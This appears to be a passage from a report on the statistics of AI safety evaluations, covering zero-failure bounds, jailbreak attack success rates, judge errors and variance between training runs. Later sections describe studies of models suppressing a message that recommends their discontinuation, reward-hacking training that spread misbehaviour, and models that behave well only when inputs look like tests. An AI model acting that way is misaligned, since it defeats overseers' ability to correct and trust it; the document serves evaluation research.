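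Evaluators can prevent some of these failures by wiping the agent's memory between tests, using one fixed version of the model and running the tests in random order. Shuffling makes the test results exchangeable with each other, but not with the results of prompts that users send next month.

Human testers also create dependence between trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an expert who sends a model a hundred attacks, adapting each one to the last reply. Kaur counts these attacks as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or seed and carrying nothing over.

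### Runs without a failure

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of misbehaviour, and sees none. The observed rate is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that p is zero. A clean series has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

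p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean trials the bound is therefore about 1%, and after 300,000 it is about 0.001%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were claiming that their operations had no complications, for series of more than 30 operations.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a series of 300 trials without a failure would occur at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. That probability would be a credence, and calculating it requires a prior distribution.

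With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), a clean series leads to Beta(1, n + 1), and p has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1). After 300 trials this bound is 0.99%, almost the same as before, but the agreement depends on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors with an equally good claim to be neutral give quite different answers. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives about 0.64% after 300 clean trials, and with Beta(a, a) the bound approaches zero as a does. All these priors also start with a 50% probability that p is above one half, which hardly anyone would believe about a product on sale.

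Winkler and colleagues prefer to use prior knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans, and none has a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients, so a doctor might have expected a similar rate for the new one and been 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the doctor's 95% bound would be 0.11%. This bound is reasonable if the doctor has grounds for comparing the two agents, but it depends heavily on that comparison.

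They also warn that a high estimate is not always a cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The conservative upper bound on the test's false-positive rate, 3/13,000, gave her about a 2% probability of having the disorder, while their best estimate, 1 in 14,000, gave about 5%.

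How much a clean series shows also depends on which rates one is comparing. This table uses Kaur's figures.

| Misbehaviour rate | Clean trials to rule it out at 95% confidence | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold from this rate towards half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model misbehaves on none of them, the odds that its misbehaviour rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 times their original value. One failure among the 520 would have changed these odds more, raising them to 1.54 times their original value. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are adequate for common kinds of misbehaviour but far too small for rare ones.

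### Prompts sampled many times

These figures assume independent trials, so they can be badly wrong when many of the responses share a prompt. Suppose an evaluator draws m responses to each prompt, n in total, and any two responses to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of the observed rate is then

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second factor, the design effect, arises because each result is correlated with m − 1 others. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate.

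With 100 prompts, 50 responses to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 responses are equivalent to about 196 independent trials. Ten responses per prompt would have been equivalent to about 182, so the last 4,000 responses added about 14. More responses to these prompts could not raise the total above 200. Sampling 5,000 prompts once each could provide 5,000 independent trials.

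If none of the 5,000 responses shows misbehaviour, the naive bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, while using the effective sample size of 196 gives about 1.5%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only a rough method and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own misbehaviour probability drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 0.7%, still eleven times the naive figure. Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to borrow a value from other tests.

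The 0.06% bound is valid for the average rate over those 100 prompts, but generalising to other prompts requires the correction.

Published results don't always make clear which rate they measure. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. A user would want to know the share of responses that were harmful, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

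### Intervals for small evaluations

The most common way to put error bars on a rate θ̂ from N trials is θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N). This formula comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. For 30 trials, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0% if there are no failures and from −3.1% to 9.8% if there is one, although a rate can't be negative.

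Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often in smaller evaluations. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For no failures in 30 trials, both have an upper end of about 11%. For one failure in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 16.7%.

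Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes, which favoured the Bayesian method. The simulation is also less informative about rates close to zero, which matter most for serious misbehaviour. Bowyer and colleagues consider another standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, too wide, but Kaur recommends it for reporting safety results. When the purpose is to set an upper limit on the rate of a dangerous behaviour, an interval that is somewhat too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

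Bowyer and colleagues found that when results are grouped by prompt or topic, even the usual correction for clustering fails in small samples. The alternative is to model the groups explicitly. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a framework for this, HiBayES, which treats repeated runs as nested within questions and questions within subject areas. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also recommends explicit models, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is.

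### Deterministic faults and the operational profile

Software engineers had to reconcile determinism with failure probabilities long before language models existed. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli observe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and a given input in a given internal state either triggers one or doesn't. In that sense a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs come from an unpredictable environment, so its failures are unpredictable too.

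The distribution of inputs that a system meets in use is its operational profile. If Q(x) is the share of input x in the profile, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, the failure probability per input is

p = the sum of Q(x) f(x) over all inputs x.

For example, a billing program that fails only on invoices dated 29 February has a failure probability of about 0.07% for a company that sends the same number of invoices every day. The same program has a failure probability of zero for a company that never sends invoices on that date. For a language model, f(x) is the probability of misbehaviour on prompt x, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and the rest of the formula is the same.

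Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. To predict failures in use from failures in testing, engineers need test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs in use.

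A clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption connecting test prompts to real ones. Suppose a model always misbehaves in a language that makes up 0.01% of test prompts and 90% of real ones. A random test of 520 prompts would find no failures about 95% of the time. Kaur also compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers. They may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

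### How low a rate testing can establish

Some failure rates are too low to demonstrate even with a perfectly representative test. A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This target isn't excessive, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini.

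Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

When engineers fix faults as they find them, the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini explain that each later fault therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program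 would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

AI evaluators can run trials faster than aircraft testers, because a response may take only seconds and they can generate thousands at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A developer could probably collect 300,000 clean responses, but showing that fewer than one response in a billion is dangerous would take about three billion. The judge would also have to be reliable, because if it misses half of all misbehaviour, n clean responses support a bound of only 6/n rather than 3/n. For agents whose tasks last many hours, testing times are closer to those for aircraft.

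Autonomous vehicles are an intermediate case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on US data for 2013. By the 3/n rule, a vehicle would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. At the time, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

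### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 275 million miles does not reflect anything engineers knew before the vehicle went on the road. A Bayesian could include this knowledge in a prior, but after a failure-free series the answer is very sensitive to the prior's exact shape, and nobody can justify every detail of that shape. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which they specify only a few facts about the prior and then assume the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. For a failure-free series, the method works as follows.

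1. State what the evidence before testing supports. Here it is a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method also uses a lower limit on the rate, since tyres can burst however good the software is.
2. Choose the claim to establish, that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε.
3. Out of all the priors that fit step 1, find the one that gives the claim the lowest probability after n clean trials. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p.
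4. Apply Bayes' theorem to that prior. The probability of the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

5. Set this equal to 0.95 and solve for n, which gives approximately n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

The prior in step 3 is the worst because its good systems only just meet the goal and its bad ones only just fail the claim, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart.

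Suppose engineers aim for a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers and are 90% confident before road testing that they have succeeded. To show that it is at least as safe as a human driver, they then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million given by the 3/n rule. They would need about 273 million miles if they were 50% confident, and 476 million if they were only 10% confident. However many miles the vehicle drives without a death, they cannot claim a rate below the engineering goal, because their confidence from step 1 is only that the vehicle meets that goal.

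The same formula applies to a language model. If we are already 90% confident that its misbehaviour rate is at most 0.001%, about 755 clean independent trials would support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, compared with 2,995 under the 3/n approach. The smaller number depends on that prior confidence, θ, being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe, and on parts simple enough to verify, such as a subsystem that stops the car. Developers of language models have much less evidence of either kind.

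The method is less convincing once failures occur. To claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion. The conservative figure is higher because the worst-case prior now assumes that any vehicle meeting the goal is almost perfect, which few engineers would believe, and 43 deaths would be nearly impossible for such a vehicle. Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst case for every purpose. The prior that is worst for the probability of meeting a target may be too optimistic about, for example, the expected number of failures.

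### Changed systems and changed users

Developers update models often, and users keep finding new uses for them. Past trials therefore seem useless, because they were run on a system or under an operational profile that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini accepted much of this reasoning in 1993, writing that engineers could not use failures in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

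A small update doesn't justify throwing away all the evidence, though. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a case where engineers assign a probability φ to the new version being no worse than the old one. If φ is 1, every clean mile by the old version counts for the new one. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed, the new version needs about 19 million more when φ is 99%, and about 170 million more when φ is 80%. For the language model, the corresponding numbers are about 200 and 1,900 clean trials on top of the original 755.

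With 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain this apparently absurd result by noting that the old version started with a 90% probability of meeting the engineering goal, while the only assumption about the new one is that it is probably no worse. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it just bad enough to fail the claim. More failure-free trials of the old version can't rule that out, and beyond a certain point they increase the testing the new version needs. If the developer has independent grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, it can start again and need only 69 million miles.

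The same calculation covers a vehicle that moves to another city, with φ as the probability that the new roads are no more dangerous for it. A simpler method works when evaluators know something about both operational profiles. If no input is more than c times as common in the new profile as in the old one, and the system's behaviour on each input has not changed, the new failure rate is at most c times the old one. With c equal to 5, for example, the bound after 300 failure-free trials rises from 1% to 5%. If some of the new inputs could not occur in the old profile, no value of c is large enough, and those inputs need separate trials.

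## Experiments that repeat a response, an attack or a training run

The calculations above assumed that the evaluator had already decided what counts as one trial. An evaluator can repeat a single response, a series of attempts at the same request, or the training that produced the model. Each result is called a failure rate, but these rates can differ greatly, even for the same model.

### The same prompts, many times

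Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly gave 90 prompts to four models. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a public collection of risky requests, with five from each of 18 categories such as fraud and privacy violations. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all old or small by current standards. Broadwater drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8, and used GPT-4o mini to judge them.

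The judge sorted responses into safe, harmful, incoherent and "non-refusal", which means the response hedges or partly complies with a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. The failure rate depends on which of these categories count as failures. These are the rates for two of the models at temperature 0, all calculated from the same 9,000 responses per model.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
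|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful responses, non-refusals and incoherent responses | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, but it could be 2.5 or 11 times as bad, depending on the definition. The choice of prompts mattered too. On a separate set that Broadwater used for calibration, Gemma's rate at temperature 0 was only 5.5%.

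Temperature had no consistent effect. On the calibration prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose to 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, failure rates hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of the four models, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to about 3%. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent responses, which perhaps became rarer at 0.8. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made small Llama models more harmful on average but made no clear difference to Mistral models.

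Broadwater argues that tests with one to three responses per prompt understate the risk. This is right about individual prompts. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, three responses will all pass 94% of the time, whereas 100 responses will all pass only 13% of the time. But the average failure rate over all responses has the same expected value whether the evaluator draws three responses per prompt or 100, although drawing 100 makes the estimate more precise.

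Gemma's safety score was 0.978 out of 1 in Broadwater's three-response test, which gave half a point for each non-refusal. The same scoring gives about 0.88 for the 100-response test. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the tests probably differed in something besides the number of responses, perhaps the judging.

The number of responses needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In a shorter paper on the same study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater reports that a few prompts caused most of the failures in the three-response test, and that estimates stabilised after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, recommends at least three. The models Larsen tested switched between refusing and complying on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at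 temperature 1. Three responses may be enough to see whether a model usually refuses a request, but they give very little information about a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that even hundreds of responses per prompt are probably too few to understand how often a model misbehaves.

Repeating the prompts does not make them representative of real use. Broadwater converts Gemma's 19.5% into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, which would be correct if users sent only those 90 prompts, in equal numbers. If one real query in 1,000 were like them and the rest never caused a failure, there would be about 20 failures per 100,000. Broadwater acknowledges that the estimates hold only for the operational profile tested and leave out agents' memory, correlated failures and changes over time.

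A different set of prompts can reverse a comparison between two models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a Llama model with a version fine-tuned (given further training) on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned version was much less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

### One attempt or the best of many

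Companies often hire people, or use other models, to try to make a system misbehave, which is called red teaming. They then publish an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is usually the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests. A goal is a harmful request, and the attacker may get many attempts at it.

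They argue that a comparison between two such rates is meaningful only if both estimate comparable quantities. To define the estimand, testers have to specify

- a success criterion, which states exactly which responses count as undesired;
- a goal distribution, which states what population of harmful requests the test is about and how common each kind is;
- the conditions, such as what attackers know about the system and what resources they have;
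- a rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

The judge and the list of test requests are only stand-ins for the first two, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that the list can be a poor one. They checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study and concluded that only one was a request that a model would clearly break OpenAI's rules by complying with. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless ones raises a model's attack success rate, even though it is not a failure.

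The rule for combining attempts can make an even bigger difference. In 2023, a team led by Yangsibo Huang reported that its new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's open model Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older method. The team drew one response to each request for the older method. For its own method, it drew 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising, and sent that one to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year survival rate.

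If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 0.98. A request that works one time in a hundred will therefore almost certainly count as a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampler settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

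As an extreme example, suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% for one attempt and still 20% for the best of 49. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the rate is 20% for one attempt but more than 99.99% for the best of 49. To calculate the rate for repeated attempts, one therefore needs to know how the probability of success varies from request to request, not just its average.

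In another rerun, they sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, without an attack method. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods, which also gave each about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent effect of the attacks may have come from the number of attempts.

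The single-attempt rate suits a user who asks once, and the best-of-K rate suits an attacker who can keep trying. If a service suspended accounts after five attempts, K would be 5, and a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 4.9% of the time.

With agents, people may care more about whether every run goes well. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of an agent on each of 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent solved 47 of the tasks (44%) at least once, but only 14 (13%) all three times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

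### Errors by the judge

Even if two tests have the same estimand, a judge that makes mistakes can give them different results. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

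TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. For one system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. For the other, the figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 0.46. The second system looks safer although the two are equally safe, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem because it is the same for both.

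False positives do the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of responses, and the judge recognises 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times too high. One can solve the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

But this works only if the judge's error rates are known very precisely. If someone estimated the false positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected figure would be 0.2%, twice the true rate. An estimate of 1.1% would make it slightly negative.

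Judges can make large errors. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often small models failed to refuse harmful requests worded to get around their safety training. The average was 52.8% with their main judge, but it often missed refusals, and they adjusted the figure to 27.8% after auditing its labels. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack's measured success rate was 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

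### Repeating the training

So far the model's weights have stayed the same. If someone trains the model again, the weights change, and the rate with them.

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied how often repeated training goes wrong. They fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers to questions, using four amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. A run failed if the resulting model scored below 70% on a test where guessing would score 50%. These failures are poor performance and don't involve a model deceiving or harming anyone.

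For one recipe, most of the 59 runs scored around 97%, but 12 failed, scoring below 70%, and some of those were close to guessing. The average was 88.4%, a score that almost no run had, and a reader couldn't tell from it that about one run in five failed. Of the 36 recipes, 27 had an average above 70%, but 15 of those 27 failed more than 10% of the time.

Choi and colleagues define a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except the random draw. A recipe includes the base model, the data, the procedure, the software and a "randomness policy", which specifies what may vary between runs. In their experiments, each run had a new seed. The seed determined the examples drawn from a fixed pool, their order, the starting values of newly added weights, and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training.

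A trial description consists of the recipe, the test and the pass mark, and its randomness policy specifies what varies and how. Keeping the same examples in every run and changing only their order would be a different trial, possibly with a different failure rate. The pass mark can matter just as much. Out of 59 runs, one recipe had no failures with a pass mark of 50%, 24 with a pass mark of 55% and 46 with a pass mark of 70%. Another recipe never failed in 59 runs on its original data, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues adapted it to data about dialogues.

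Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards (the documents that accompany released models) of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that none gave the share of training runs that fail, and only three gave results from more than one run. They propose that developers also publish a recipe card giving the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure probability. As with the zero-failure bound for responses, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that a training recipe fails at most 10% of the time.

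Other studies also find large differences between training runs, though they repeat each recipe far fewer times. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times with different seeds. After four passes through the data, one copy fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another 82%. They drew these responses at temperature 0.7, so part of the gap comes from sampling. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on building a small Turkish language model, describes three training runs on identical data. The three resulting models failed 3, 9 and 18 of the 50 trials in a test called the "identity gate".

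Chang and colleagues trained 150 models, each with a billion parameters, to separate the effects of different stages of training. They did three runs of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text) on each of 25 datasets, then ran safety training twice from each pretrained model, with different random seeds. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. All three shares are quite uncertain. The share for data, for example, could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

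They also compared which prompts each model failed on. The failures of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for models from different runs on the same data. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.84. More than half of the model cards in a random sample by Choi and colleagues list a seed, usually 42, but anyone who retrains a model with the listed seed may get one that fails on different prompts.

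Researchers who compare training methods therefore need to count training runs as well as responses. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, which made it misbehave in other situations. They tested whether training it first on thousands of invented documents that described such cheating as acceptable would reduce the misbehaviour, but the model misbehaved more. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

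There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores together in the group of four. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%. Treating every test result as a separate trial would make the evidence look much stronger, but would ignore that some runs may have turned out worse than others by chance.

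### A model trained only once

Nobody is likely to train a frontier model 59 times to measure how often it turns out badly. Chang and colleagues mention an experiment with ten models of seven billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and frontier models take far more. *SHARD* (2026) fine-tuned much smaller models, but retraining them all with several seeds was still not feasible. It sampled several responses to each prompt instead, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining.

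Evaluators can still measure how often the released model misbehaves, but however many responses they sample, they have only one trial of the training procedure. They therefore know almost nothing about the probability that running the same procedure again would produce a model with some dangerous trait. If the one model seems safe, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 95%.

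For a finite frequentist, the training procedure's failure probability is 0, because the procedure has run once and did not fail. A long-run propensity theorist can say that the probability has some other value, which seems more sensible but does not help to find that value.

Developers can get some indirect evidence. They can repeat the later, cheaper stages of training from the same pretrained model, but this leaves out the differences between pretraining runs, which appeared to matter more in Chang and colleagues' small models. They can repeat the whole process with small models and assume that large ones vary in the same way. Or they can count how many of their past models had the trait, but those models were trained on different data with different methods, which raises the reference class problem.

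The chance that a released model is a failure also depends on whether the developer releases every model it trains. According to two of the model cards that Choi and colleagues surveyed, the released model was the best of three. If a training recipe fails 20% of the time and the runs are independent, the best of three fails only if all three do, which happens 0.8% of the time. This assumes that the developer's test can identify a failed run, which is doubtful if the failed model behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

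A 20% failure rate in training affects users differently depending on whether they share a model. If a company fine-tunes a separate model for each of 1,000 customers, about 200 of them will get a bad one. If all 1,000 use the same model, there is a 20% chance that everyone gets a bad one and an 80% chance that nobody does.

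## Experiments that vary the model's circumstances

Running a model many times on one prompt shows how often it misbehaves there, but not what would make it misbehave more or less often. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose that evaluators replace the single rate with a function,

p(v | π, θ).

Here v stands for a behaviour, such as lying to a user, π for the features of the context that affect the behaviour, and θ for the properties of the system that affect it. For a given system, the function might assign lying a different probability depending on whether anyone will check the answer.

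The proposal treats a model's capabilities and inclinations as dispositions. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would probably break if hit hard enough, and an engineer can measure its fragility by finding how much force that takes. Evaluators usually call a model's inclinations its "propensities". This report uses "behavioural tendencies" instead, because Popper's propensities belong to a whole set-up, whereas Voudouris and colleagues attribute dispositions to the system.

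Once evaluators have decided which system they are measuring (the model alone, for example, or the model with its filters), they need to take three steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context cause the behaviour.
2. Define and measure those features without looking at how the system behaves.
3. Vary the features systematically and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

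The second step prevents circular reasoning. If evaluators call a situation tempting because models misbehave in it, they learn nothing from finding that models misbehave in tempting situations. Voudouris and colleagues raise the same objection to statistical methods that infer a question's difficulty from how many systems fail it. With these methods, adding stronger systems to the sample changes every score, even though the existing systems have not changed.

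They also distinguish demands from incentives. Demands make a behaviour harder to carry out, as longer numbers do in arithmetic. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands. Incentives make the system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour. For example, a model's willingness to give forbidden advice might depend on how urgent the user's need seems or whether anyone is monitoring the conversation.

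They argue against benchmark averages with an analogy. Someone without a theory of heat dips eight objects, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, in a cup of tea. Five react, so the person reports that the tea's temperature is 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the number depends on which objects were used and cannot be used to predict how a new object would react. Similarly, a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark does not show which problems the model can solve.

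This is a good objection to calling the average a measurement of mathematical ability, but a weaker one to using it as a forecast. If the benchmark has the same mix of problems as a customer's work, the 62.5% average is the forecast the customer needs.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran a large experiment of this general kind at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They placed 23 models in 11 simulated work environments, some of them variations on the same scenario. In one environment, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of processors. A judge model, GPT-5, looked for a specific "unsanctioned" action in each environment, such as suppressing the message about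 discontinuation or failing to send the email.

The researchers varied 12 factors, although seven of the 11 environments left out between one and three of them.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Whether the instructions discourage misaligned actions |
| Whether its goal conflicts with the humans' goals | Whether they encourage independence or consultation |
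| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | How they tell the model to reason |
| Whether humans will review its actions | How much irrelevant material the environment contains |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | The label that marks its reasoning |

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents with almost any goal will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Such an agent should respond to a threat of replacement but not to the date.

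For each run, software drew a value for every factor independently at random. The judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 132,669 of 628,653 runs, or 21%. Järviniemi and colleagues are more interested in how the rate changes with the factors. If a model interferes with its own shutdown in a carefully constructed scenario, it may tend to preserve itself, or the scenario may be contrived enough to produce almost any behaviour. Testing whether the model still interferes without the threat helps to tell these explanations apart.

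### From a coefficient to a probability

The analysis uses logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action | F₁, …, F₁₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))).

The odds of an unsanctioned action (its probability divided by the probability of no such action) are exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)), where b is a baseline for one model in one environment and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the coefficient for the current value of factor i. Adding 0.41 to the sum multiplies the odds by exp(0.41), or about 1.5.

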